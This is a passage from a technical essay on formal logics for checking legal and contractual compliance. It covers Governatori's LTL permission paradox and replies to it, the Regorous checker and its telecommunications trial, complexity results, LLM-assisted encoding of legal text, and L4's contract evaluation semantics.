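A direct translation breaks down at once. If there is a court order, the prohibition G¬*A* contradicts the permission F*A*, so Governatori adds "no court order" to the conditions of the prohibition. The defence in Section 2 should apply only to a violation, which would be G¬*A* ∧ *A*. But that can never be true, because *A* cannot be false at every moment and true now. He therefore gives ⊗ a temporal definition. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ holds from now on, or if φ fails at some moment and ψ holds then or later. The statute becomes:

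- N1: ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*)
- N2: *C* → F*A*
- N3: G¬*A* → G¬*D*
- N4: F*A* → F*D*

N3 and N4 come from Section 3. Collecting medical information is forbidden if collecting personal information is forbidden, and permitted if collecting personal information is permitted.

Suppose the company collects both kinds of information on Monday and destroys the personal information unread on Tuesday, and there is never a court order. N1 is true because *B* follows *A*, and N2 is true because there is no order. On Monday, N3 is true because its condition, that *A* never happens, is false, and N4 is true because *A* and *D* both happen. From Tuesday on, the company collects nothing and all four formulas stay true. By the first premise, the company has complied, although Section 3 forbade what it did.

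F*A* is supposed to mean that the collection was permitted, but the illegal collection itself makes the formula true. Governatori concludes that LTL might be unsuitable for modelling norms. Governatori and Hashmi made the same kind of argument against frameworks for checking business processes in *No Time for Compliance* (2015). The abstract of a later talk, on ACSW's conference page *Professor Guido Governatori*, states the conclusion about LTL without the "might".

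The original paper is more careful than the talk. It concedes that the example refutes only one translation into LTL, not LTL itself, and that F is an odd way to express permission. But it argues that anyone who rejects F must either find another translation or accept that LTL cannot express permissions. The statute shows that permissions can determine which prohibitions are in force.

The paradox does not depend on time either. In standard deontic logic, something is permitted if it is true in at least one acceptable world. The company collects personal information in at least one world where violations are repaired, so if such worlds count as acceptable, the collection is permitted here too. Governatori conjectures that every logic that defines permission this way has a version of the problem.

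### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, give up translating the norms one by one. They write a formula for each verdict instead:

- Strongly compliant: G(*C* ∨ (¬*C* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*D*))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬*C* ∧ *A*) ∧ G((¬*C* ∧ *A*) → F*B*) ∧ G(¬*C* → ¬*D*)
- Violating: F(¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F*B*)))

The first formula holds if the company never collects information of any kind without a court order. The second holds if the company collects personal information without an order at least once, destroys it after every such collection, and never collects medical information without an order. The third holds in all other cases, so each trace satisfies exactly one of the three. The company's trace satisfies the third, because it collected medical information on Monday without an order.

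Alechina and colleagues attribute the paradox to reading "permitted" as "will eventually happen". Under N2, a company with a court order will eventually collect personal information, although the statute only permits it to. N4 has the same fault. N3 was meant to extend one prohibition to another, but once the company has collected personal information, N3's condition is false, so N3 no longer restricts anything.

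Their diagnosis gains support from traces that neither paper discusses:

| Trace | Statute | N1 to N4 | The reply's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order; collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread | Not compliant | All true | Violating |
| No order; collects personal information only, then destroys it unread | Weakly compliant | N4 false | Weakly compliant |
| Has an order; collects nothing | Compliant | N2 false | Strongly compliant |
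| Has an order on Tuesday only; collects both kinds that day and keeps them | Compliant | N1 false | Strongly compliant |

The first two rows show the most serious problem with the translation. Under N1 to N4, a company that commits only the repairable violation fails the test but would have passed if it had also collected medical information. This happens because N3 and N4 together make F*A* and F*D* equivalent. Governatori notes the equivalence in a footnote and calls it harmless for his purpose, but a translation with this consequence probably can't tell us much about LTL.

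The result in the fourth row has a different cause. Because there is no court order on Monday, N1 counts any collection from that day on as a violation, even one made under Tuesday's order. The reply's formulas instead check whether there is an order at the moment of collection.

### One destruction, many collections

In both papers, repairing one violation can make a formula true even if a later violation is never repaired. Suppose a company without an order collects personal information on Monday, destroys it unread on Tuesday, collects more on Wednesday and keeps it. ¬*A* ⊗ *B* is true when evaluated on Monday, because it requires only one violation that *B* accompanies or follows, so Wednesday's violation doesn't affect the result. Governatori's check would still detect that violation, since he requires N1 to N4 to be true at every moment of the trace, and N1 is false on Wednesday. But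 a program that evaluates a formula only at the start, which is the usual convention in LTL, would miss it. Putting G in front of N1 would make such a program check N1 at every moment too.

The reply's formula for weak compliance checks every collection, but one destruction can count as the repair for all of them. If the company collects information on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and *B* is true on Thursday, then F*B* was true on each of the earlier days and all three violations count as repaired. That is correct if the company destroyed all three batches on Thursday, but not if it destroyed only Wednesday's. N1 has the same weakness. As with repeated fines, the modeller needs a separate label for each batch.

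Neither paper's formulas set a deadline for the destruction, so no finite record can show that the company failed to carry it out, just as none can show a failure to pay "eventually". The three formulas can sort infinite traces, but an auditor may be unable to reach a verdict. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a real rule would have a time limit, such as the next state. They also suggest that "not read until destroyed" would be better than *B*. With that change, the violation is definite as soon as the company reads the information, but a company that never reads it can still delay the destruction forever.

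The longer version of their reply, in the Journal of Applied Logics' special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), includes a general formula for duties with deadlines. It uses operators that refer to the past, which make LTL more convenient without allowing it to express anything new. A duty is violated at a given moment if three conditions are met:

- the deadline has arrived;
- the goal is not true;
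- neither the goal nor the deadline has been true since the event that triggered the duty.

For Section 2, the trigger would be an unlawful collection, and the deadline might be the end of the next day. A monitor can evaluate this formula immediately because it depends only on what has already happened. The missing deadline is therefore a fault in the example, not a limitation of LTL.

### Where the permissions went

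The reply shows that LTL can sort traces into compliant and non-compliant ones, but does not represent the permission in Section 3. Alechina and colleagues worked out themselves that collecting personal information is permitted exactly when there is a court order, and wrote *C* wherever the statute refers to that permission.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if a trace satisfies a formula exactly when it complies with the norm the formula expresses, then negating the formula for an obligation cannot express the absence of that obligation. Suppose a formula φ means "*p* is obligatory". Then ¬φ should mean "*p* is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it and should satisfy ¬φ. A trace that complies with the obligation would therefore satisfy both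 φ and ¬φ, which is impossible.

The proof assumes that ¬φ tests compliance with the permission, just as φ tests compliance with the obligation. Reading ¬φ simply as "the obligation was violated" avoids the contradiction, and the reply's formulas use this reading. However, it leaves no formula to express that an act is permitted.

This matters when the law changes. Suppose the legislature wants to let doctors collect personal information in an emergency, *E*. It only has to add one sentence, because Section 3 then automatically lets those doctors collect medical information too. In the reply's formulas, the modeller has to replace *C* with *C* ∨ *E* in six places. Defining a new statement, "may collect personal information", would reduce this to one change, but someone would still have to work out which exceptions belong in the definition and revise it whenever they change. With defeasible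 rules, the modeller can add the exception as a new rule and give it priority over the prohibition.

Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, met this difficulty in the US rules for blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as another rule specifies, and that other rule exempts source plasma. A third requires hepatitis B tests to use a screening kit, so it applies only where the first rule requires a test. Three short rules like these are easy to combine into one formula. However, the full version of the first rule has six exceptions, with further qualifications of their own, and the same statement can be an exception to several rules. The combined formula can be exponentially larger than the original rules.

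One solution is to extend LTL. Each rule is labeled as an obligation or a permission, and its conditions can refer to what another rule implies. When the conditions of a permission are met, the checker annotates that moment of the trace, whether or not anyone uses the permission. The conditions of other rules can then refer to the annotation.

The privacy statute needs this. Section 3 could forbid collecting medical information unless the court-order exception has left a note that permits collecting personal information. The company had no order on Monday, so there would be no note and the prohibition would stand. Collecting the information illegally could not create a note. The logic that avoids the paradox was available six years before the paradox, but it is not plain LTL and takes more computation. To evaluate a reference, the checker may have to prove that one temporal formula implies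 another, which is PSPACE-complete in general. Dinesh and colleagues found a pattern in the blood-bank rules that allows tests requiring less computation.

### Deriving the formulas from deontic rules

Governatori anticipated that one could list all the acceptable traces and then write formulas to fit them. He considered this useless, because people would first have to work out which norms hold and when. Neufeld and colleagues automate much of that work. The modeller writes the norms in a defeasible deontic logic. For every combination of basic facts, a program derives what is obligatory and checks whether the facts satisfy it. The resulting LTL formula states that the combinations that fail this check never occur. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, but the program has to run only once.

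One test of the method used a game in which a merchant, a software agent that learns from rewards, crosses a forest and gathers wood and ore. The merchant may pick up wood if it is carrying none, and if it may pick up wood, it may also extract wood from a tree. The second permission therefore depends on the first, as in Section 3 of the statute. On the best path that satisfied the formulas, the merchant took wood from only one tree, as it did under a supervisor program that checks the deontic rules at every move.

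Temporal formulas can reflect a permission that depends on another permission, provided that the reasoning is first done in a different logic. The formulas are also slightly too strict, because they describe extracting wood as being next to a tree at one moment and next to cut wood at the next. A merchant who already has wood and walks from a tree to a neighbouring spot where wood is lying fits the same description, so the formulas would forbid that move too.

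Contrary-to-duty obligations were harder to handle. In another version, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas and, if it enters one, must negotiate by handing its goods to the bandits. A formula for strong compliance forbids dangerous areas altogether, so the merchant could not leave home, because the only way out led through one. A formula for weak compliance requires only that the merchant hand over its goods when in danger, and the best path under that formula went through both dangerous areas. The supervisor program produced the behaviour Neufeld and colleagues wanted.

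The reply's classification of privacy violations has a similar limit. A company that unlawfully collects information once and then destroys it is weakly compliant, and so is one that does this every day. If one violation is unavoidable, the classification gives no reason to avoid a second.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) address this by attaching a penalty to each violation in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) develop the approach further in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. If an agent must achieve α before δ once β has happened, the formula for a violation is F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)), where F is "eventually" and U is "until". After a violation the formula's monitor resets, so the agent can incur the penalty again. They penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance because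 an agent also complies when a duty is not in force, and could therefore prolong its run to collect rewards.

Separate formulas for permissions describe when an agent is exempt from a particular duty, so a modeller can add an exception without rewriting the duty. Even so, according to the 2026 paper, no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation, and LTL alone does not tolerate conflicts between norms. The formulas identify violations and exemptions, and the penalties give the agent a reason to avoid violations.

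Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance*, instead add time to their logic of violations, so obligations and reparation chains keep their own symbols. A tool for the privacy statute could use either approach, but it would need a record of what was permitted at each moment, because this cannot be determined from a trace of what the company did.

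## Checking a process design against a body of rules

Governatori's compliance checker, Regorous, uses a body of rules to derive what the bearer must and may do at each task of a trace, and compares this with the state of the world. It does not infer permissions from conduct. The rules are written in FCL (Formal Contract Language, also called Formal Contract Logic), which combines defeasible rules with reparation chains.

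### Rules, exceptions and priorities

Some FCL rules only define a term. For example, one of Governatori's rules classifies a customer who has spent more than $1,000 as a premium customer. Other rules impose an obligation, grant a permission or start a reparation chain. Their conditions can include obligations and permissions, so one norm can depend on another, as in Section 3 of the privacy statute.

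The Australian telecommunications code contains a typical exception. Suppliers that are not subject to the Privacy Act must not disclose personal information about a complaint, except as required to manage the complaint with the industry's ombudsman or with the consumer's express consent. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, encode this clause as three rules. Without the conditions that do not matter here, they are:

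- r1: personal information ⇒ [O] ¬disclose
- r2: personal information, ombudsman's request ⇒ [O] disclose
- r3: consumer's consent ⇒ [P] disclose

Suppose the ombudsman requests a complaint file and the customer has not consented. Rules r1 and r2 both apply, and they require opposite things. The program derives a conclusion only if a rule for it has its conditions met and every rule for the opposite conclusion either has an unmet condition or is overridden by a stronger rule. *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) gives the full definition. If the coder declares r2 stronger than r1, written r2 > r1, the supplier must disclose the file.

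Without that priority, neither rule defeats the other, so the program derives neither duty. The checker would report no violation whether the supplier disclosed the file or refused to, and the coder would get no error message about the missing priority.

Consent works slightly differently because r3 grants a permission. While r3 applies, the program cannot derive the prohibition in r1, even if the coder has set no priority between the two rules. But it needs r3 > r1 to derive the permission, which matters if another rule depends on that permission. If consent obtained by deception should not count, the coder has to add a stronger rule that forbids disclosure in that case, since only a rule that imposes an obligation can restore the prohibition.

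The same scheme handles reparation chains. The program moves to the next link only if it can derive both that the current link is obligatory and that its content is false.

### Four traces of a complaint

Suppose a supplier handles emailed complaints in four steps, two of which involve a choice. The modeller annotates each task with its effects:

1. Receive the complaint: "complaint", "not acknowledged", "not credited".
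2. Either acknowledge it ("acknowledged") or let the time limit pass ("late").
3. Resolve it: "resolved".
4. Either credit the customer's account ("credited") or close the file without a credit ("closed").

The supplier must acknowledge the complaint within the time limit, and company policy adds a credit as the reparation:

complaint ⇒ [OANPNP] acknowledged ⊗ [OANPNP] credited

Regorous generates a trace from the model and goes through its tasks in order. At each task, it updates the state with the new effects and passes the result to a rule engine, which derives the obligations that now come into force. Regorous adds these to the obligations carried over from the previous task and marks each one as fulfilled, violated or pending. If it finds a violation, it checks whether the bearer has repaired it. For the trace in which the supplier misses the time limit but later credits the account,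 the steps are as follows, with the duty to credit starting at the task after the violation:

| Task | New effects | Obligation in force | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the complaint | complaint, not acknowledged, not credited | Acknowledge | Pending |
| Let the time limit pass | late | Acknowledge | Violated |
| Resolve the complaint | resolved | Credit | Pending |
| Credit the account | credited, in place of "not credited" | Credit | Fulfilled, which repairs the violation |

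Regorous then checks the other three traces in the same way. In two, the supplier acknowledges the complaint in time, so there is no violation whether or not it also credits the account. In the last, it misses the time limit and closes the file without a credit.

The duty to credit the account is still pending at the end of that trace. A real supplier might pay the credit a week later, but the checker has to return a verdict on the trace as it stands. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, assume that the last task of a trace meets every remaining deadline, though they accept that obligations can outlast a process in practice. Under that assumption, the supplier also violates the second link, and nothing repairs that violation.

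Regorous accepts repaired violations, so three of the four traces pass and the process is partially but not fully compliant. When a process fails, Regorous lists the traces, tasks, rules and obligations involved. Here the designer would learn that the problem lies in the last choice, and could fix it by requiring the credit whenever the supplier has missed the time limit.

Governatori's *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology* uses "weakly compliant" for a trace with only repaired violations. It calls a process with at least one compliant trace "partially compliant", but a remark about complexity uses the older term, "weakly compliant", for such a process too. A manager who reads that the complaint process in the example is "weakly compliant" might therefore conclude that the supplier always makes amends, although in the last trace it does not.

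### The telecommunications trial

Governatori's team tested Regorous on the 2012 telecommunications code in May and June of that year. The code was due to take effect in September, and operators would then have to attest every year that they complied with it.

The section on complaints has about 100 paragraphs and draws on about 120 defined terms. The team translated it by hand into 176 rules containing 223 propositions, and 33 of these rules only define terms for the others. The rules include 90 distinct achievement obligations, compared with 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones. The team set only seven priorities between rules, so either the section contains few exceptions or the team wrote many of them into the conditions of the rules.

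The industry partner had no process models, so the team drew them with members of the partner's staff who knew the code but had never used such models. The team first modelled the existing processes, and Regorous found several areas in which they would not comply with the new code. The partner already knew about some of these problems, but others were new to its business analysts and turned out to be real. The team then corrected the processes and added some that the code newly required.

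This produced six models. Regorous checked five of them in seconds. The largest had 41 tasks and took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

The trial is good evidence that the method can handle a real code and find problems that a company has overlooked. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the paper does not count the problems or compare them with the findings of an independent audit. Nobody would have noticed if Regorous missed a violation. The results also depend on how well the staff described their own work, since a checker cannot find a violation in a step that the model leaves out.

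### How the number of traces grows

Regorous examines traces one at a time, so its running time depends on how many traces the model allows. The largest model in the trial had 12 decision points, 11 with two branches and one with three. Without loops, these allow at most 2<sup>11</sup> × 3 = 6,144 combinations of branches. The model probably allows far fewer, because one choice can bypass later ones. Its shortest path has 6 tasks, and its longest path without a loop has 22.

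Each additional two-way choice can double the number of combinations. Twelve more would multiply it by up to 4,096. If the running time grew in proportion, a 40-second check would take about 45 hours. Parallel branches also add traces, because each possible order of their tasks is a separate trace. Two parallel branches with five tasks each can interleave in 252 ways.

Loops can make the number of traces infinite. Regorous avoids this by unfolding each loop once, which is enough for many rules but not for those that depend on repetition. If a code forbids suppliers from asking a customer for the same documents more than twice, the violation occurs only on the third pass through the loop, which the checker never reaches.

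### How hard the problem is in general

A better program might reach a verdict without examining every trace, but complexity theory limits how much better it could be. A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, for example with its square or cube. For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, but no known method always finds one that quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of counterexamples.

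Partial compliance asks for a solution, namely one trace that complies. Full compliance fails if there is a counterexample, namely one trace that does not. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, distinguish eight versions of these problems for processes without loops. There can be one obligation or several. The obligations can apply throughout the process, or only between a trigger and a deadline. Their parts can be limited to literals, which are single statements such as "paid" or "not paid", or can include compound formulas such as "paid or disputed". The results are:

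| Obligations | Full compliance | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One, always in force, literals only | P | P |
| Several, always in force, literals only | P | NP-complete |
| One, conditional, literals only | P | Not known in 2021 |
| Several, conditional, literals only | P | NP-complete |
| Any of these with compound formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

Full compliance is harder to check when the rules contain compound formulas. The proof turns the question of whether a formula is a logical truth into the question of whether a process is fully compliant. For the formula "paid or disputed", it builds a process that starts with both statements true. A first choice then makes "paid" either true or false, and a second does the same for "disputed". The only obligation is to keep the formula true throughout. In one of the four traces both statements become false, so the process is not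 fully compliant and "paid or disputed" is not a logical truth. The formula "paid or not paid" would hold in every trace.

The same construction works for any formula, with one two-way choice for each statement in it. A fast test for full compliance would therefore also be a fast test for logical truth, which is a coNP-complete problem. The construction needs only one obligation, which is always in force, so even the simplest version of the problem with formulas is hard.

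The number of obligations matters for partial compliance but not for full compliance, at least when they contain only literals. If every trace must meet every obligation, a program can check the obligations one by one. This does not work for partial compliance, because a single trace has to meet all of them. Suppose a supplier's process has two branches, where the first meets only its duty to the customer and the second meets only its duty to the regulator. Checking the duties one by one would find a trace that meets each, even though no trace meets both.

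The table's most useful result is that a program can check full compliance with several conditional obligations in polynomial time, using a method from the 2020 paper by Colombo Tosatto and colleagues. The process must have no loops and must consist of properly nested blocks, and the obligations may contain only literals. The method searches for a violation, which for an achievement obligation is a stretch of a trace from the trigger to the deadline in which the required statement never becomes true. The program represents the process as a tree of nested blocks, examines the individual tasks and combines the results from the bottom up, so it never lists the traces.

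This special case excludes rules whose trigger combines two statements, such as a rule for complaints that are both urgent and unresolved. The method also does not account for reparations, so a missed acknowledgement would make the complaint process fail the check even if the supplier always paid the credit.

Unless P equals NP, no method is fast for every possible process, but a method may still be able to skip most of the traces in the processes that companies use. The hardness results therefore don't support Governatori's inference that examining every trace is optimal. He reports that Regorous has several strategies for reducing the computation, and that pilot projects in banking, insurance, telecommunications and building suggest that the theoretical limits matter little in practice. The 40-second check is consistent with this, but it used a model with 12 decision points, so it cannot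 show how large a process has to be before the limits matter.

### Turning legal text into rules

In the telecommunications trial, checking the largest process took the computer less than a minute, but people had to write the 176 rules first. Most of the compliance methods López and Hildebrandt reviewed depend on such manual work, which includes selecting the relevant documents and resolving their ambiguities. Few of the tools had reached regular use, and most of the studies did not cover changes in the law.

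Encoding legal texts is slow. According to Horner and colleagues, anecdotal evidence from large projects suggests that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. A single article of the telecommunications code can be that long. They add that the experiment by Cristani and colleagues, which measured how long people take, confirms this rate.

Participants in that experiment also tested their rules on short cases. One text was the Italian law on homicide, which sets a prison sentence of at least 21 years, or life if the killer uses poison or acts with premeditation. Cristani and colleagues show part of the encoding:

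- ⇒ O¬death ⊗ basic punishment
- poisonous means ⇒ O¬death ⊗ life imprisonment
- premeditation ⇒ O¬death ⊗ life imprisonment

In the test case, Mario buys arsenic and poisons his brother Alberto, who has mistreated him for years. The rules yield life imprisonment, but the coder supplied much of the legal judgment. One of the coder's rules states that buying arsenic and giving it to Alberto amounts to premeditation, which a court would have to decide. The first rule has no conditions, so it also applies to Mario and yields the basic punishment, and the coder still has to specify that life imprisonment replaces it.

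Cristani and colleagues warn that coders leave out exceptions they consider obvious. For example, someone who encodes a ban on running in a quiet area may not think to mention people who cannot run. Cristani and colleagues also warn that team members may use different names for the same thing, and they recommend a shared glossary, written guidelines and repeated rounds of correction.

Even experienced coders often disagree about how to encode a provision. In an experiment by Horner and colleagues, three of them encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic, the type of logic on which FCL is based. When they worked independently, none of their rules matched exactly, and only 3% matched in meaning. After they agreed on a list of terms and encoded the provisions again, between 10% and 30% of the rules matched exactly, and between 26% and 53% matched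 in meaning.

Accuracy is hard to establish because a program that perfectly matches a human encoding has reproduced one team's reading of the law, and there may be no correct encoding to compare it with. Horner and colleagues point out that only the courts can interpret the law authoritatively, and that they do so only for provisions that matter to a dispute.

Language models could reduce the work of writing formal specifications. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (Zitouni, Anda and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4o was asked to translate a four-clause contract for the sale of a computer into Symboleo, a language that describes the parties' obligations and powers, such as a buyer's power to cancel after a late delivery. The researchers tried 38 combinations of instructions and counted errors of 16 types,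 each weighted from 2 to 4. The total weight of the errors was 177 without a grammar or examples. It fell to 64 with three examples of translated contracts, which still means at least 16 errors in translating four clauses. Zitouni and colleagues argue that correcting a faulty draft is usually much quicker than writing one from scratch, but their experiment did not measure this.

In a 2025 study, Horner and colleagues tested several language models on 22 short passages about complaints from the telecommunications code used in the Regorous trial. They compared the output with 52 rules written by people. One of the best results came from a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on 44 other passages of the code. It produced 45 rules, of which 36 (80%) matched human rules in both their conditions and their conclusions. These matches covered 69% of the human rules. Another five had a matching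 conclusion but the wrong conditions.

In the comparison with the human rules, the models never confused obligations, prohibitions and permissions with one another. Some of their apparent errors were defensible. For example, the code requires suppliers to explain their internal priorities to customers who are dissatisfied with the time limits and to customers who want urgent treatment. The human encoding covered only the first group, so the models that covered both lost points.

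However, the missing 31% is a serious problem for a compliance checker. The checker accepts a process that violates a duty if the rule imposing that duty is missing. It also reports violations that did not occur when it lacks a rule that states an exception.

Inconsistent names can have the same effect. The human coders used one name, "resolvable15Days", wherever the code refers to resolving a complaint within 15 days, while the models produced several variants. A program treats each variant as a different statement, so a fact recorded under one name does not trigger a rule that uses another. When given a list of earlier names, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places.

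Cross-references failed for a similar reason. Under the code, a supplier may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with one of three other clauses. The models created a statement for compliance with each clause, but the rules they wrote for those clauses never made these statements true. A supplier that had complied with one of the clauses would therefore still appear to be in violation if it closed the complaint without the customer's consent.

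The output would also need more work before Regorous could use it. Horner and colleagues asked the models only for obligations, prohibitions and permissions, with one conclusion per rule. They did not ask whether an obligation concerned achievement or maintenance, and a rule with a single conclusion cannot contain a reparation chain. They also left out priorities because these were rare in the passages they used. In the confidentiality clause, which they gave the models as a worked example, this omission removes the supplier's duty to answer the ombudsman.

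The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Recent work also divides the task differently. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) has a language model translate traffic rules into Prolog. The model first identifies who does what and under which conditions, and then describes the situation in full, including facts that the rule leaves implicit. It then converts the description into logical statements and finally writes the code. The second stage addresses the unstated conditions that Cristani and colleagues warn about. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) combines AI agents with human checks for European data protection law.

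Cristani and colleagues compare verdicts rather than comparing encodings rule by rule, since two encodings can use different names and different numbers of rules and still give the same verdict in every case. A coder decides a case, the program decides the same case from the encoded rules, and any difference shows that something needs review. If a supplier complies with one of the three clauses and closes the complaint without the customer's consent, for example, the coder would find this lawful, but the program would report a violation. This case alone would be enough to reveal the broken cross-reference in the telecommunications rules.

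## Following a contract as events arrive

Two parties carrying out a contract have seen only part of its trace. After each event, they want to know the residual obligation, meaning what is still owed, by whom and by when.

One way to compute this is to treat the contract as a value, like a number, and write a function that takes a contract and an event and returns the contract that remains. If Seller must deliver and Buyer must then pay, only Buyer's duty to pay remains after delivery. The program can continue without a record of the delivery, because the new contract contains everything that still matters.

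L4 works this way. An older copy of Legalese's *DEONTIC* names Hvitved's dissertation as the theoretical foundation.

### How L4 reads events

An L4 rule states who must do what, how long they have, and what follows:

```
PARTY  Seller
MUST   delivery
WITHIN 14
HENCE  FULFILLED
LEST   BREACH BY Seller BECAUSE "late delivery"
```

HENCE introduces what happens if Seller delivers in time, and LEST introduces what happens if Seller does not. Either can lead to a final verdict, as in this example, or to another rule.

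The rule has no verdict until a program evaluates it against a start time and a list of events, each of which records who did what and when. The function that does this is called EVALTRACE, and its type is roughly:

contract × start time × events → contract

The output is a contract again, and Legalese's *DEONTIC* distinguishes three kinds: FULFILLED, BREACH, or a rule that is still waiting. The program takes the events in order. For each one it moves the clock forward to the time of the event, shortens the time left accordingly, and does one of three things:

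- If the deadline has already passed, it takes the branch for a missed deadline, whatever the event was.
- If the event is in time and the party and action match, it takes the branch for the action.
- If the event is in time but doesn't match, it skips the event and goes on to the next.

Legalese runs a delivery rule like the one above four times, starting at day 0:

| Events | Result |
|---|---|
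| Seller delivers on day 10 | FULFILLED |
| Seller delivers on day 20 | BREACH by Seller |
| Buyer "delivers" on day 10 | Seller must deliver within 4 days |
| None | Seller must deliver within 14 days |

In the second run, an inspection by Buyer on day 20 would have given the same verdict as the late delivery. In the third run, the wrong party acted, so only the date of the event matters, and Seller has 14 − 10 = 4 days left.

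A program can store the result of the third run and continue from it weeks later, but it has to resume the clock at day 10, where the earlier events stopped. If Seller then delivers on day 13, the contract is fulfilled. If the programmer restarts the clock at 0, the remaining 4 days end on day 4, so the same delivery is a breach.

In the terms used earlier, an L4 duty is a non-preemptive achievement obligation. If Buyer pays before Seller has delivered, the payment doesn't count, because the program skips it while waiting for the delivery. The duty isn't perdurant either. Once the deadline has passed, only what the drafter wrote after LEST remains, so the drafter has to restate there any debt that should survive its due date.

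L4 tests a PROVIDED condition on an action against one event at a time. In an exercise from Legalese, a buyer must pay at least 500 within 30 days. A payment of 200 on day 10 doesn't meet the condition, so the program skips it, and a payment of 600 on day 20 fulfils the duty. Two payments of 300 would therefore not fulfil it. A contract that allows part payments needs a rule that keeps track of the balance. Legalese's *Module A3* has one for a loan, in which each instalment paid leads to the same rule with a smaller balance, and a missed instalment leads to a rule about late payment. L4 could handle Hvitved's instalment sale, where the amount due depends on earlier payments, in the same way.

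### Why silence is not a breach

The last row of the table is correct even though nobody delivered anything, because the program receives the same empty list of events on day 3 and on day 300. EVALTRACE takes a start time but no current time, so it can determine how much time has passed only from the events. Until the list includes an event after day 14, the program cannot distinguish a seller who is late from one who still has time.

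The design checkers in the previous section could treat every remaining deadline as falling at the end of the trace, but while a contract is still running, its trace has not ended.

Any event after the deadline triggers a breach, even one unrelated to the duty. L4 has an artificial event, WAITUNTIL, for when nobody does anything. It matches no party or action and only advances the clock. Legalese's *EVENT* gives a seller 3 days to deliver and then supplies a single WAITUNTIL 10, which produces a breach. Whoever operates the contract therefore has to send WAITUNTIL events regularly, for example every morning. Otherwise a party that breaks off all contact will never be in breach.

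In Hvitved's definition of a contract, the verdict on a missed deadline records the time of the deadline, no matter when anyone notices the miss. In L4, however, the time of discovery can affect what is owed, because any fallback starts then.

### Permissions that run out

The branch that the program takes depends on the keyword:

| Keyword | The party acts in time | The time runs out |
|---|---|---|
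| MUST | HENCE | LEST |
| SHANT ("shall not") | LEST | HENCE |
| MAY | HENCE | HENCE |
| DO | HENCE | LEST |

The row for MAY is easy to misuse. Not using a permission is not a breach, so L4 follows HENCE whether or not the party uses the permission. This is harmless if HENCE leads to FULFILLED, but if it leads to a duty that should arise only when the party has used the permission, the duty arises either way.

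The tutorial itself seems to contain this mistake. In Legalese's *Module A2*, a general pattern for appeals provides that a party MAY lodge an appeal within a certain time, HENCE the appeal body MUST decide it within 90 days, LEST the appeal body is in breach. If the party has 21 days and doesn't appeal, then under the documented rule the first event after day 21 leads to HENCE, and the appeal body must decide an appeal that nobody lodged. If it doesn't, it will eventually be in breach. The older copy of Legalese lists "Nothing" as the consequence of an unused permission, so the pattern may have been written when it still worked. If the pattern used DO instead of MAY, with a LEST that leads to FULFILLED, the appeal body would have a duty to decide only if the party appealed.

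### What a deadline can be counted from

The time limit in a WITHIN clause runs from when the duty becomes active. For the first duty in a contract, that is the start time. For a duty after HENCE, it is the time of the event that fulfilled the previous duty. For example, if Buyer confirms an order on day 10 and Seller then has 5 days to ship it, Seller's deadline is day 15. According to Legalese, there is no syntax for a deadline on a fixed date or one counted from some other named event. An earlier grammar, in the L4 documentation's *Why use L4?*, listed absolute dates among the possible deadlines but left their syntax undefined, described there as "a can of worms".

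For the first duty, a drafter can get around this by counting the days from the start date to the deadline. If the clock starts on 22 December, "by 1 January" becomes WITHIN 10. This doesn't work for duties later in a chain, because the drafter can't know in advance when they will start.

Another of the tutorial's patterns can easily give the wrong deadline. For "within 30 days of receiving notice", Legalese adds the day of the notice to the 30 days and puts the sum after WITHIN, so a notice on day 10 gives WITHIN 40. The deadline is correctly day 40 if the duty has been active since day 0. But if the duty becomes active when the notice arrives, which is the more natural way to write it, the deadline is day 50.

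The deadlines of recurring duties can drift for the same reason. L4, like CSL, expresses a recurring duty as a rule that calls itself, and in L4 the call comes after HENCE. Suppose a tenant must pay rent every 30 days and makes the first payment early, on day 25. The next 30 days start then, so the second payment is due on day 55 instead of day 60. A tenant who always pays five days early will have made six payments by day 150, when a fixed schedule would have required five.

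The drafter can work around this by making the payment date part of the action "pay the rent" and calculating the next period from it, since a rule after HENCE can use data from the event that led to it. The documentation doesn't present this as a workaround, and the drafter has to trust that the recorded date matches the time of the event. In CSL, the drafter can name the time remaining when an event arrives and use it in later deadlines.

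The numbers after WITHIN have no unit. They can be days, hours or business days, as long as the whole contract uses the same one. Since a contract may well mix units, Legalese offers a rough conversion of five business days to seven calendar days. This turns ten business days into 14 days, which is right if there are no public holidays. It turns three into 4.2 days, although three business days from a Friday end on Wednesday, five days later. Where a statute requires something "as soon as practicable", the drafter has to pick a number, and the tutorial's suggestions range from 1 day to 30.

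### Can a late act satisfy the fallback?

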